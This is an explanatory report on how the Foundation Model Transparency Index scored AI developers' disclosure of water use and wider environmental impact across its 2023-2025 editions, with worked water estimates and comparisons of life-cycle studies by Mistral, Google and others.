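# The Foundation Model Transparency Index and the disclosure of AI's water use and wider environmental impact

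## What did the index ask about environmental impact beyond carbon?

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI companies on how much they disclose about the models they build. Researchers at Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) run it with colleagues at other institutions, including Princeton and MIT, and have published editions in October 2023, May 2024 and December 2025. Each edition has 100 yes-or-no questions, called indicators, and a company earns one point for every yes. Most cover matters such as training data, safety testing and terms of use, but a few cover the environmental impact of building a model. In the first two editions, one of these covered every environmental effect other than carbon emissions, including the use of water and metals. The 2025 edition has a question about water alone.

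A foundation model, such as the language model behind a chatbot, is a large AI model that a company trains on broad data and that people then adapt to many uses. Training is the computation that sets the model's internal numbers. Hundreds or thousands of specialised chips process trillions of words over weeks or months, adjusting the numbers as they go. Engineers do many runs to try out mixtures of data and settings before the final training run, which produces the released model. Inference is the computation done each time the finished model answers a request.

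Chips in data centres turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat. Many data centres remove that heat by evaporating water, which often takes less electricity than mechanical chilling, but the evaporated water does not return to the local supply. Many power stations evaporate water too, so a model can account for water use even if its data centre uses none for cooling. Making the chips and servers also requires mining and refining copper, gold and various scarcer metals.

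### How a company gets its score

The index team scores each developer (the company that builds the model) on one flagship model. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) explain in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* that the choice of model depends on the resources that went into it, its capabilities and its effect on society. The indicators cover three stages: the resources that go into a model, the model itself, and its distribution and use. The environmental questions belong to the first stage, which the team calls "upstream".

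The team has changed how it gathers evidence. In 2023 it searched public sources for information on ten companies. In 2024 it asked companies to write reports addressing each indicator, and 14 did. Companies could earn points for information they first published in these reports, and Stanford CRFM (2024) found a substantial amount of it. The 2025 edition combined the two methods. Only seven of the 23 companies approached agreed to report, so the team compiled reports on six more from public material, with an AI agent helping in the search. (For the upstream indicators, the agent found almost nothing that the human searchers had missed.) IBM, for instance, could answer the water question directly in 2025, whereas for Anthropic or xAI the team began with what the company had already published.

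Two members of the team score every indicator independently. There were 1,300 pairs of judgements in 2025, and the two scorers agreed on 89.4% of them, up from about 85% in the earlier editions. They settled the other 138 by discussion. The team then sends every company its provisional scores, even if it submitted no report, and the company can correct the record or dispute the scores. Wan and colleagues report that these exchanges raised scores by an average of 9.7 points in 2025, when the average final score was about 41. A company with a zero for water in the published index had therefore seen the provisional zero and had a chance to respond.

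### The indicator of 2023 and 2024

"Broader environmental impact" was indicator 26, the last of seven on compute (computing power). The other six covered the amount of compute, the time it took, the hardware, the hardware's owner, the energy (number 24) and the carbon emissions (number 25). Indicator 26 asked, "Are any broader environmental impacts from building the model besides carbon emissions disclosed?" In the notes for scorers, which Stanford CRFM's *IBM* (2024) reproduces, the team gave two examples, water for cooling data centres and metals for specialised hardware. The team acknowledged that nobody had an authoritative list of such impacts, so it would give the point for "a meaningful, though potentially incomplete, discussion".

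For energy and carbon, a developer had to give a figure to at least one significant digit, such as 500 megawatt-hours or 500 tonnes of carbon dioxide, and make clear whether it covered a single training run or others as well. Indicator 26, which covered wider environmental impact, did not require a figure, a unit or a particular method.

This was a reasonable way to begin, because there was no agreed list of impacts. To require a number, the team would have had to decide which impact mattered most. But much depended on the word "meaningful", which the notes did not define. Two decisions from 2024 give a better idea of what qualified.

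IBM passed. Its technical report on the Granite model included the company's water usage effectiveness (the litres of water a data centre uses on site for each kilowatt-hour its computing equipment consumes) and some related impacts. The scorers did not ask IBM to convert this rate into a total, although the report also contained an energy figure that would have made a rough total possible.

AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, did not earn the point, although it had acknowledged that training might have further impacts, mentioned cooling water as an example, and linked to the sustainability programmes of its cloud providers, Google and Amazon. Stanford CRFM's *AI21 Labs* (2024) explains that none of this set out the impacts of training Jurassic-2, the model under review. So a developer could earn the point under the old indicator without disclosing any totals, but it had to write about its own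 model rather than about data centres in general.

### The water indicator of 2025

The team rewrote most of the index for the December 2025 edition. Wan and colleagues count nine unchanged indicators, 36 made by modifying, splitting or merging old ones, and 55 new ones. "Broader environmental impact" is no longer on the list. Number 28, "Water usage for final training run", now follows the energy and carbon indicators. Its position and subject suggest that it replaced the old indicator. That inference is fairly safe, because the compute group is otherwise much the same and none of the other 99 indicators covers an environmental effect beyond energy and carbon. The December 2025 edition was still the latest on the index's home page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), in July 2026.

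The new question is "Is the amount of clean water used in building the model disclosed?" According to the notes in Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report*, the developer should give an amount to one significant figure, usually in megalitres (millions of litres), and describe how it arrived at it. An estimate is acceptable. In the team's sample answer, an imaginary developer has used 10,000 megawatt-hours of electricity. It multiplies this by a published average for American data centres, 1.8 megalitres per 1,000 megawatt-hours, to get 18 megalitres, which it reports as 20. A developer that knows its energy use can therefore easily make an estimate without measuring its water use.

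Wan and colleagues write that they made the criteria for several indicators stricter because earlier editions had given points for disclosures that were of no use to anyone. Their example is a company that describes its language model as capable of "text generation". A paragraph on the importance of cooling water might draw the same criticism.

Asking for a quantity lets readers compare developers' water use, or check it against the energy figure requested two questions earlier, but the comparison is still rough. IBM reported 2.1 megalitres, which it calculated by multiplying its energy use by 2.83 litres per kilowatt-hour, a rate measured at its own data centre. Writer, a company that sells language models to businesses, used a rate of 0.2 litres per kilowatt-hour from the literature and reported 0.03 megalitres, which it called a lower bound. Stanford CRFM gave both companies the point.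 The two rates differ by a factor of fourteen, and the difference may be due as much to how the rates were obtained as to how the data centres use water. The notes do not specify whether the figure should include water used by power stations, or whether "usage" means all the water a site takes in or only the part it does not return.

The new indicator's clearest omission is metals. A developer that published a careful account of the materials in its chips could have earned the point under the old indicator but would earn nothing under the new one. The same is true of electronic waste and the water that chip factories use. The old wording was weak because it let developers choose which impact to write about, but it also let them earn the point for impacts the team had not thought of.

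The new indicator also weakens the coverage of experiments, though less obviously. The old one covered "building the model" and was not limited to the final training run. The new one is slightly inconsistent. Its title mentions only the final training run, but its definition keeps the phrase "building the model", and its notes allow a figure that includes other runs if the developer makes this clear. In practice, developers can choose whether to count their experiments.

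The omission can be large. Writer put the compute for its final run at 1.2 × 10²⁴ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) and the compute for the whole project at 3 × 10²⁵, 25 times as much. If water use rises roughly in line with compute, a figure for the final run would cover about 4% of the water used to build Writer's model. Stanford CRFM records a ratio of about nine for IBM, though IBM's larger number covers a whole family of models and so overstates the gap for any one of them. The 2025 edition has a separate indicator for compute including experiments, but no equivalent for water.

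Neither version covers inference, so a developer could earn the point without disclosing how much water its model uses to answer requests after release.

### When somebody else holds the figure

Many developers rent their chips from a cloud company and have no access to the data center's meters. The earlier editions of the index made no allowance for this. They were similarly strict about disclosing protections for the workers who prepare training data. In 2024, AI21 Labs explained that its contracts did not allow it to publish those details, and Stanford CRFM withheld the point because the information had to be public.

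In 2025 the team relaxed the requirement. A developer that cannot measure or estimate its water use because another party has not provided the necessary information can now earn the point by stating what it lacks and why. Wan and colleagues add that the developer should name that party. If a contract forbids disclosure, they generally give the point to a developer that is clear about the obligation.

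AI21 Labs scored zero on the energy, carbon and water questions in the 2025 edition. It answered all three with the same paragraph about cooling water and its providers' sustainability programmes that had failed the year before. In Stanford CRFM's *AI21 Transparency Report*, the scorers observe that the paragraph contains neither an estimate nor a sufficient explanation of why the company could not make one. AI21 Labs had named its cloud providers, Amazon and Google, in another answer, but had not said that they were withholding something it needed.

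The exception is narrow because it applies only to a developer that cannot even estimate. Writer also trained on other companies' hardware, from Lambda Labs and Amazon, but it produced an estimate from its chip-hours, an assumed power draw and a rate from the literature. Any developer that knows how many chips it rented and for how long could do the same. Still, the rule has some merit because it stops penalising a developer for a cloud company's secrecy and puts that company's name on record, where customers and regulators can find it. But a developer can now earn a point for water without the public learning anything about its water use.

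### Three disclosures under both versions

Three invented answers illustrate the difference, each written as if by a developer describing its own flagship model. The scores below are based on the two sets of notes and the decisions on IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs.

| Invented disclosure | 2023 and 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| A paragraph explaining that the model trained at a site with evaporative cooling in a dry region, and what this means for the local supply, with no number | 1 | 0 |
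| "Training used about 3 million litres of water", with the energy figure and the rate behind it | 1 | 1 |
| A statement that a named cloud company holds the energy and water data, has declined to share them, and that the developer therefore cannot make an estimate | 0 | 1 |

Small changes in wording would alter some of these results. If the paragraph in the top row described data centres in general rather than the site in question, it would fail under the old indicator as well, as happened to AI21 Labs. The developer that reported 3 million litres would lose the 2025 point if it left out its method. Saying only that "our cloud provider has the figure" would probably fail in 2025, since it does not explain what information is missing or why the developer cannot estimate it.

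The top and bottom rows swap scores between editions. Under the old indicator, only the developer that described its cooling earned a point, whereas in 2025 only the developer that knew nothing did. A company could therefore have gained or lost a point in December 2025 without disclosing any more or less about its water, and anyone comparing a company's environmental points across the three editions should allow for this.

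## How is a model's water and material footprint measured?

Water withdrawal is all the water a site takes from a source. Water consumption is the part it does not return, mostly because the water has evaporated. For example, Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer, withdraws 3,000 cubic metres of municipal water a year, consumes 1,500 of them and discharges the rest into the sewers, according to *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (Léobet, Lavallée and Lorré, 2026).

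The gap between withdrawal and consumption is much wider at power stations, since many of them run river water through the plant once and return it warmer. *Making AI Less "Thirsty"* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) gives American averages of about 43.8 litres withdrawn and 3.1 litres consumed for each kilowatt-hour generated. It projects that AI worldwide will withdraw 4.2 to 6.6 billion cubic metres of water in 2027, about half as much as the United Kingdom withdraws, and consume 0.38 to 0.60 billion. Withdrawal is the better guide to how heavily a site depends on its water source, while consumption better shows how much less water remains for everyone downstream. The studies of individual models below report consumption.

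### Cooling, electricity and hardware

In a common type of data centre, air or liquid carries heat from the chips to a loop of chilled water, and a second loop carries the heat to a cooling tower outside. The tower sprays the warm water into a stream of air, and some of the water evaporates, taking heat with it. Minerals build up in the remaining water, so operators regularly drain some of it and add fresh water.

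The term "closed-loop" can mislead. In *Estimating data center water use*, a review of 31 studies, Masanet (2026) points out that a sealed loop may still pass its heat to equipment that evaporates water. Dry coolers avoid this by blowing outside air over sealed pipes, but they have usually needed more electricity, and generating it may use more water elsewhere. Masanet expects the trade-off to ease as AI servers start to tolerate coolant at 45°C or more, because outside air can cool a liquid that hot in most climates.

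Power stations consume water mainly in their cooling towers, while hydroelectric dams lose it through evaporation from their reservoirs. The share of this evaporation attributed to electricity depends partly on convention. An analyst can count all of it or only the increase since the dam was built, and can assign that amount entirely to power generation or divide it among power generation, irrigation, flood control and recreation. Masanet cites American figures for hydropower that range from 4.32 to 84 litres per kilowatt-hour depending only on these choices.

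Making the hardware also takes water, including ultrapure water for the chips. Li and colleagues propose spreading the water used to make a server over its working life and assigning each model a share based on how long it uses the server. They had no data to do this for their own example, and the available data has barely improved since. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, assume 0.003 litres per GPU-hour (one graphics chip working for one hour), which comes to 0.25% of their total water use. They call this a rough approximation because chip makers disclose nothing. López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues (2026), in *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research*, left manufacturing water out of their study of Moshi, a speech model from the French laboratory Kyutai, although they believe the amount is considerable. So nobody has the data to tell whether hardware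 accounts for a trivial or a large part of a model's water use.

### The formula

Li and colleagues, whose corresponding author is Shaolei Ren of the University of California, Riverside, set out the method that later studies have adopted for cooling and electricity:

water = computing energy × (WUE + PUE × electricity water intensity)

Computing energy is the electricity the servers use, in kilowatt-hours. Multiplying it by the data centre's water usage effectiveness (WUE), in litres per kilowatt-hour, gives the on-site water use. Electricity water intensity is the litres of water power stations consume to generate one kilowatt-hour, and it depends on the local mix of coal, gas, nuclear, hydro, wind and solar.

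Power usage effectiveness (PUE) appears only in the off-site part. It is the data centre's total electricity divided by the electricity its computing equipment uses, so at a PUE of 1.2, every kilowatt-hour of computing requires another 0.2 for fans, pumps, chillers and other equipment. Power stations must supply all 1.2 kilowatt-hours. WUE needs no such adjustment because it is defined per unit of computing energy.

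These rates all change with the weather and the time of day. The full formula adds up the water over successive periods, but Li and colleagues use annual averages for a rough estimate. Companies also calculate WUE in two different ways, some from water consumed and others from water withdrawn. *Reviewing fleet average onsite water and infrastructure energy efficiency*, a 2026 summary on the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey's website, compares the twenty largest data centre operators. Amazon Web Services funded the work it summarises. Seven of the operators publish no WUE, and some of the others do not make clear which version they use.

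Li and colleagues applied the formula to GPT-3, the 2020 language model from which OpenAI developed the first ChatGPT. OpenAI had trained it in Microsoft's data centres, but the location was not public. Li and colleagues used an existing estimate that training took 1,287 megawatt-hours, along with Microsoft's American averages (a WUE of 0.55 and a PUE of 1.17). This gave about 700,000 litres of water on site and 4.7 million at power stations, or 5.4 million in all. The total would be 2.3 million litres with Ireland's rates and 15.3 million with Washington State's.

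"Making AI Less 'Thirsty'" assumes that GPT-3 uses 4 watt-hours for a medium-length response. At average US water-use rates, that comes to 17 millilitres of water, of which only about 2 are for cooling on site. Allowing for differences between locations, the paper concludes that GPT-3 consumed a half-litre bottle of water for roughly every 10 to 50 responses. This estimate is for an old model and is a poor guide to how much water a chatbot uses now.

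### A worked example

In its report for the 2024 index, Writer disclosed 812 megawatt-hours of energy use. If this is computing energy, we can estimate the water used by assuming a WUE of 1.8 litres per kilowatt-hour (the rate in the index team's sample answer for 2025), a PUE of 1.2 and an electricity water intensity of 3.1 litres per kilowatt-hour. On-site use is 812,000 × 1.8, or 1.46 million litres, and off-site use is 812,000 × 1.2 × 3.1, or 3.02 million litres, for a total of 4.48 million litres. The sample answer counts only on-site use, so a developer that followed it would report about a third of the total.

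Newer data centres can have rates much lower than 1.8. Amazon's *Water stewardship* page gives an average of 0.12 for its cloud business in 2025, and the rate for consumption should be lower because Amazon counts withdrawal. Using 0.12 cuts the on-site water by 93% but the total by only 30%, because most of the water goes to generating electricity. Using Amazon's PUE as well, which its *2025 year in review* puts at 1.14, lowers the total slightly further, to 2.97 million litres. Changing the location has a larger effect. The last two rows below use Li and colleagues' water rates for electricity generation in Texas and Washington State, which gets much of its power from dams.

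| Assumptions (PUE 1.2 throughout) | On site, million litres | Power stations, million litres | Total, million litres |
|---|---|---|---|
| WUE 1.8, electricity 3.1 | 1.46 | 3.02 | 4.48 |
| WUE 0.12, electricity 3.1 | 0.10 | 3.02 | 3.12 |
| WUE 0.12, electricity 1.287 (Texas) | 0.10 | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| WUE 1.8, electricity 9.501 (Washington) | 1.46 | 9.26 | 10.72 |

The same energy figure can therefore produce estimates from 1.35 to 10.7 million litres, without any extreme assumptions. In a similar exercise for the United States, Masanet found that the choices researchers made in published studies could change the estimate about 24-fold.

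The energy figure is uncertain. Writer reported using 1,024 GPUs for 74 days, which is about 1.82 million GPU-hours, but it gave the total as 910,000, almost exactly half. Only half the chips may have been running at a time, or there may be an error. If Writer calculated its energy use from the lower number and the higher one is correct, every amount in the table should double.

### Mistral's life-cycle assessment

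A life-cycle assessment covers more than the formula because it includes a product's impacts from raw materials through manufacture and use to disposal. The French developer Mistral commissioned one for its language model Mistral Large 2 and published the results in July 2025. According to Mistral AI's *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* (2025), the company worked with ADEME, the French agency for ecological transition, and the consultancy Carbone 4. The study followed a "frugal AI" method from the French standards body AFNOR and the international standards for life-cycle assessment. Two other consultancies, Resilio and Hubblo, reviewed it.

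Mistral's measurement covered the manufacture of the servers and the electricity used by GPUs, other processors and cooling equipment. Its totals up to January 2025 were 281 million litres of water, 20.4 kilotonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent and 660 kilograms of antimony equivalent, a measure of resource depletion. For one answer of 400 tokens (word fragments, perhaps 300 words in total) from its assistant Le Chat, it reported 45 millilitres of water, 1.14 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent and 0.16 milligrams of antimony equivalent, excluding the impact of the user's own phone or computer.

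It is unclear what the totals cover. Mistral calls them the footprint of training, but in the same sentence describes them as the impacts after 18 months of use. The Decoder's *Mistral AI publishes the first comprehensive life cycle assessment* takes them to include both training and 18 months of operation, which seems the more natural reading. If so, readers can't work out how much water the final training run used, which is the figure needed for the 2025 index. Mistral describes the study as a first approximation. It had to estimate the impact of making GPUs, a significant part of the total, because there is no reliable inventory of what goes into them.

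### Antimony equivalent and other measures of metal use

To measure depletion, life-cycle assessments weight each kilogram of material by how fast people are extracting it and how much is left. Without these weights, a kilogram of gold would count the same as a kilogram of iron, although the world has far less gold to extract. The usual formula divides a material's annual extraction by the square of its reserves. It then divides the result by the same quantity for antimony, a scarce element that serves as the reference, so one kilogram of antimony counts as one.

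Mistral gives two of its conversion factors. A kilogram of gold counts as 2.35 kilograms of antimony, and a kilogram of copper as 0.000000161. By these factors, Mistral's 660 kilograms could represent 281 kilograms of gold or about four million tonnes of copper. The unit is useful for comparing products, but it does not measure how much metal the servers contain or how much pollution the mines caused.

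Some researchers report masses instead. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), a paper on a family of Portuguese language models, attributes 0.307 kilograms of copper, 10 grams of iron and a few grams each of tin, silicon and nickel to ten training runs. These figures are easier to picture, but they are lower bounds because they include only the metal in the finished GPUs, scaled by the share of the GPUs' working life used for training, and leave out losses in mining and manufacture.

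Counting only GPUs can also miss most of the resource depletion. López-Rauhut and colleagues estimated that developing Moshi depleted resources equivalent to 8 kilograms of antimony, as much as making 483 laptops, though their measure includes some fossil fuels as well as metals. GPUs accounted for most of the project's energy use and carbon emissions, but in the manufacture of the servers, power supplies caused the most depletion, followed by memory and then GPUs.

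*The Rising Unsustainability of AI Graphics Cards Production* (2026) cites earlier research finding that, in Nvidia's A100 graphics card, the processor and memory cause the carbon emissions from manufacturing, while the heat sink and circuit board cause nearly all the metal depletion. Nvidia has published some data on the impacts of making its newer H100 boards, but none on resource depletion. A developer that wanted to disclose its metal use would therefore have to rely on outside estimates.

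### Why Google's figure is so much smaller

In August 2025, a month after Mistral's announcement, Google published a water figure that was 173 times lower. Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, calculated that the median text prompt to the Gemini assistant in May 2025 used 0.24 watt-hours of electricity and 0.26 millilitres of water, or about five drops.

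The energy figure is fairly comprehensive. Google measured the power its machines drew in normal service, including processors, memory, cooling and idle machines kept ready in case demand rose. The AI chips accounted for only 0.14 of the 0.24 watt-hours. The water figure is much narrower. Google multiplied the energy, excluding overhead such as cooling, by its average WUE of 1.15 litres consumed per kilowatt-hour, so it counted only water that evaporated at its own data centres. It left out training, as well as the water used to generate electricity and make hardware, although it did count the carbon emissions from making hardware.

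Adding the water used by power stations, at 3.1 litres per kilowatt-hour, raises Google's figure about fourfold, to about 1 millilitre. Mistral's figure is still 45 times higher after adjusting for this difference in what is counted.

Differences between the models must account for part of the remaining gap between Mistral's and Google's figures. Mistral Large 2 has 123 billion parameters (the internal numbers set in training), according to *French AI startup discloses full lifecycle consumption and emissions*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Mistral found that impacts rise roughly in proportion to model size. Google attributes some of its efficiency to smaller models and to designs that activate only a fraction of a model for each request. Answer length also matters. Mistral specified 400 tokens, whereas Google used whatever its customers asked for.

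Using a median also lowers Google's figure. Google calculated the mean energy per prompt for each of its models, ranked the models by that mean, and reported the mean for the model that served the median prompt. Elsworth and colleagues chose a median because a small share of prompts use a disproportionate amount of energy. That is reasonable for describing a typical request, but it gives little weight to the prompts that use the most energy, and multiplying it by the number of prompts would not give their total energy use.

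The date of measurement may matter as much as any of this. At the rates in the first row of the table above, a kilowatt-hour of computing takes 5.5 litres of water, so Mistral's 45 millilitres would correspond to about 8 watt-hours. Elsworth and colleagues report that the energy for Google's median prompt fell 33-fold in a year, which implies that it was also about 8 watt-hours in May 2024. Mistral's totals run to January 2025, in the middle of that 12-month period. Mistral's announcement gave no energy figure, so outsiders cannot determine how much of the remaining gap comes from the date, the model, the length of the answer, the averaging or the hardware.

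Google was still citing the May 2025 analysis in 2026, with a note that the energy per prompt may change. Axios reported in *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026) that Google's total water use reached a record in 2025. Google had improved its efficiency per prompt, but it was building AI infrastructure even faster.

### Measurements from 2026

The best recent figures for building a model come from researchers with access to the developers' records. Morrison and colleagues studied Olmo 3, a family of open language models with 7 and 32 billion parameters from the Allen Institute for AI. They measured each GPU's power more than once a second, multiplied it by 1.74 to account for the rest of the computing equipment, and applied a PUE of 1.2. The Texas data centre evaporates no water for cooling, so their estimate of operational water includes only what power stations use,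 at 1.29 litres per kilowatt-hour.

Morrison and colleagues put Olmo 3's total water use at 15.9 million litres. The final training runs account for 2.5 million, experiments and failed runs for 10.7 million, generating synthetic training data for 2.6 million, and hardware for 40,000 litres. The Allen Institute could therefore truthfully report that training Olmo 3 used no water, 2.5 million litres or 15.9 million, depending on whether it counted power stations and experiments. The figure for synthetic data is the weakest part of the estimate. The data came from Frontier, a supercomputer in Tennessee, but the arithmetic shows that Morrison and colleagues used the Texas rates for it, including zero for cooling.

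Their breakdown also shows that reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps, take more energy to train. The last stages of training took 17 times as much energy for the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model as for its ordinary counterpart, mostly because the reasoning model generated huge numbers of long practice answers.

Experiments took an even larger share of the computing for Moshi, whose final training used less than 4% of the total. López-Rauhut and colleagues estimated from Kyutai's logs of 3,534 training runs, along with totals for the underlying language model, that the whole project used 5 gigawatt-hours of electricity and 19 million litres of water. They attribute the high share of research to Moshi's novelty, since the final run took 15.5% of the computing for its more conventional language model. They had no power measurements and assumed that the GPUs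 ran at 95% of their maximum power, which may be too high for the early experiments.

Léobet and colleagues reported just 76 cubic metres (76,000 litres) of water for Lucie, a French language model with 7 billion parameters. This figure covers only on-site water but still looks too high. Lucie used about 5% of the yearly GPU-hours on one section of Jean Zay, and they assigned it 5% of the entire centre's water, although that section draws less than half of the centre's electricity. Applying their rate of 0.07 litres per kilowatt-hour to Lucie's share of the electricity gives about 36 cubic metres.

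Power stations would add far more. Léobet and colleagues quote a rate of 0.86 litres per kilowatt-hour from EDF, the main French electricity company, which implies about 450,000 litres for Lucie. Moshi's developers trained it in Paris, on the same national grid, but the estimate of 19 million litres for Moshi works out at about 3.8 litres per kilowatt-hour. At EDF's rate, the total would be closer to 4 million litres.

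## What have developers disclosed, and why so little?

No developer earned the "Broader environmental impact" point in 2023. At least three did in 2024. In 2025, only IBM and Writer earned the water-use point that replaced it.

| Edition | Developers scored | Average total score | Developers that earned the point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 | None |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 | At least three: Aleph Alpha, BigCode/Hugging Face/ServiceNow and IBM |
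| 2025 (water only) | 13 | 41 | IBM and Writer |

The 2025 question has different requirements and the sample changed, so it would be a mistake to read the last column as a rise followed by a small fall. Of the three developers named for 2024, the team scored only IBM again in 2025.

Even the rise from 2023 to 2024, when the wording stayed the same, is weak evidence that developers became more open. IBM and the German company Aleph Alpha were new to the index in 2024, and Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models, appeared with different partners and a different model.

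### BLOOMZ and the disclosures of 2024

Hugging Face's zero in 2023 is the hardest to justify. The company had led BigScience, the research collaboration that trained the open language model BLOOM on the Jean Zay supercomputer. BigScience researchers published a detailed study of BLOOM's footprint, which put the electricity for training at about 433 megawatt-hours and included estimates of the emissions from making the hardware and keeping idle machines running. But *The 2023 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) scored Hugging Face on BLOOMZ, a version of BLOOM with extra training to follow instructions. BLOOMZ had no such documentation of its own, and the index team did not count BLOOM's.

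Without a rule like this, a developer could keep getting credit for years for good documentation of an old model. But the rule worked badly for BLOOMZ, because the extra training was short and nearly all the resources behind the model had gone into BLOOM.

Developers generally disclosed little about computing in 2023. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) put their average score for compute at 17%. In 2024 the average rose to 51%, and Aleph Alpha, BigCode/Hugging Face/ServiceNow and IBM earned all seven compute points, including the one for broader environmental impact. Asking companies for reports helped. Wan and colleagues list compute among the areas where companies revealed the most new information that year.

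IBM and BigCode each earned the environmental point for a disclosure that Stanford CRFM marked as already public, so the index had not prompted either one.

The scorers were generous in giving BigCode its point. BigCode is an open collaboration, supported by Hugging Face and ServiceNow, whose model StarCoder writes computer code. According to Stanford CRFM's *BigCode/HuggingFace/ServiceNow* (2024), the project had published the power usage effectiveness and carbon intensity of two data centres, ServiceNow's in Montreal and the Amazon site that Hugging Face used. The scorers reasoned that readers could tell from these figures which site was more efficient and so had the smaller footprint.

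But these are measures of energy and carbon, which the index already covered in separate questions. BigCode had published nothing about water or metals here. If comparing two data centres' efficiency was enough to earn the point, the study of BLOOM had a good claim to it too.

### IBM and Writer in 2025

IBM earned the water point by reporting 2.1 million litres, and Writer by reporting about 30,000. Neither relied on the exception for missing data.

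IBM's calculation is the more solid of the two, though it has weaknesses. The company multiplied 832,102 GPU-hours by 700 watts per chip, then by a power usage effectiveness of 1.3 to account for data centre overhead, which gave 757 megawatt-hours. It then multiplied that total by its data centre's water rate. If the rate is a standard water usage effectiveness, IBM should have left out the overhead, and the answer would be about 1.6 million litres.

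IBM also took the rate from an April 2025 snapshot, about half a year after it released the model. A rate for the months of training would have been better.

Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists IBM's flagship as Granite 3.3, but the water figure is for Granite 3.0 8B, an earlier model in the same series. The team accepted the figure, which seems sensible but is more lenient than the treatment of BLOOMZ two years before.

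IBM's report also contains enough information to estimate the water used for experiments. Stanford CRFM records 7.7 million GPU-hours for developing the whole Granite 3.0 family. At IBM's own rates, that comes to about 20 million litres of water.

Writer's figure is much harder to believe. Its final training run used about twice as much compute as IBM's, yet Writer reported about one seventy-fifth as much water. Part of the gap comes from the water rates, which differ by a factor of fourteen. The rest comes from the energy estimate in Stanford CRFM's *Writer Transparency Report*. Writer assumed that each chip drew 0.4 kilowatts including overhead, while IBM's assumptions imply 0.91 kilowatts.

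Writer also reported 340,000 GPU-hours for 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations, so each of its chips did about five times as much arithmetic per hour as IBM's. Both companies say they used Nvidia's H100 chips, although Writer mentions older A100s elsewhere in its report. Lower-precision arithmetic might explain some of the difference. If Writer's run had been like IBM's in all these respects, it would have used about 4.5 million litres of water, about 160 times what Writer reported.

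The two companies got the same point because the index awards it for disclosing an amount and a method, without checking whether the amount is right. A point for water is therefore no evidence that the figure is accurate. This approach is defensible, since anyone can see from Writer's published working where its estimate may have gone wrong.

### Meta, AI21 Labs and Mistral

Ten of the 13 developers disclosed nothing on energy, carbon or water in 2025 that the team could credit. The exceptions were IBM, Writer and Meta. Meta published emissions for its Llama 4 models, and Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report* refers readers to the documentation Meta released with those models.

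Meta gave two figures for emissions from the same training, 1,999 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent and zero. The first is location-based, meaning that it uses the average emissions of the grids that supplied the electricity. The zero is market-based and counts Meta's electricity as clean because the company contracts for enough renewable energy to match its annual consumption. The location-based figure is the better guide to the physical emissions from training, and a reader who saw only the zero could not tell how large they were.

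Meta did not publish a water figure, but its documentation includes most of what is needed to estimate one. It reports 7.38 million GPU-hours on chips rated at 700 watts, or roughly 5,200 megawatt-hours. At the water rate in the index team's sample answer, that would be about 9 million litres. Meta could easily have made a better estimate, because it runs its own data centres and publishes a water rate for them.

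AI21 Labs disclosed the energy used and emissions produced in training Jurassic-2 in 2024, but gave neither figure for its 2025 flagship, Jamba. For Jurassic-2, it reported 570,000 to 760,000 kilowatt-hours and "2-300" tonnes of emissions. Stanford CRFM took this to mean 200 to 300 tonnes, which is about what the American grid would produce for that much electricity.

Wan and colleagues cite AI21 Labs as a company that stopped disclosing information it used to publish. Its old numbers are still public, but they describe a model it has since replaced. Outsiders cannot easily estimate the missing numbers. Stanford CRFM records that Jamba was trained on about 1,500 chips from Nvidia and Google, but AI21 Labs did not say for how long.

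Mistral's result looks the strangest. The company scored zero on every compute indicator five months after publishing its life-cycle assessment, which gave a fuller account of a language model than any other company in the index had provided.

Mistral AI had studied the environmental impact of Mistral Large 2, but the index scored Mistral Medium 3. Mistral had also declined to write its own report for the 2025 edition. A study of this kind takes months and needs outside reviewers, while developers replace their flagship models about once a year or faster. A developer that does a thorough study will therefore often finish after the index has switched to another model. A quick estimate like Writer's can be finished before then.

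### Disclosure since 2010

The index covers only a few companies over two years. *Misinformation by Omission* (2025) covers models released since 2010, drawn from a database of notable AI models that the research organisation Epoch AI maintains. It sorts them into three groups. Direct disclosure means the developer published a figure for energy or emissions. Indirect disclosure means it published enough for others to make an estimate, such as the hardware and the training time. The remaining models have no disclosure.

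Direct disclosure was rare at first and peaked in 2022, at about 10% of that year's notable models. It then declined as companies began to sell language models and withhold details about them. By the first quarter of 2025, most new notable models again had no disclosure.

The same paper also reports which models people used in May 2025, based on data from OpenRouter, a service through which software developers send requests to many companies' models. Models with no disclosure handled 84% of the text, those with indirect disclosure 14% and those with direct disclosure 2%. The data leaves out people who use ChatGPT or Gemini directly. Including them would probably show even less disclosure, because neither OpenAI nor Google discloses the energy used to train its leading models.

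The decline after 2022 suggests that the index's improvement in 2024 had more to do with the team asking companies for information, and with which companies it asked, than with any general move towards openness. The grouping is based on energy and emissions, so it does not show how many developers gave a figure for water. That number is presumably much smaller, since a developer that has estimated its water use has nearly always estimated its energy use first.

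### Why developers say so little

Developers are most likely to cite competition as their reason for disclosing so little. If a developer publishes a water figure with its method, a rival can work out the energy used and, from that, roughly estimate the compute. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, hardware and training compute from its technical report on the model (2023), citing "the competitive landscape" as well as safety.

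The scores give this some support. IBM and Writer sell mainly to businesses and are not racing to build the most capable model. Stanford CRFM found that the four business-focused companies earned, on average, around five times as many points as the others for the resources that go into a model. The most thorough accounts of 2026 also came from outside the commercial race, and cover the Allen Institute's Olmo 3, Kyutai's Moshi and the open French model Lucie. The index scored none of these developers in 2025. Even the Olmo 3 study has a large gap, because it did not cover inference, as *A Full Accounting of Models GPU Use* points out.

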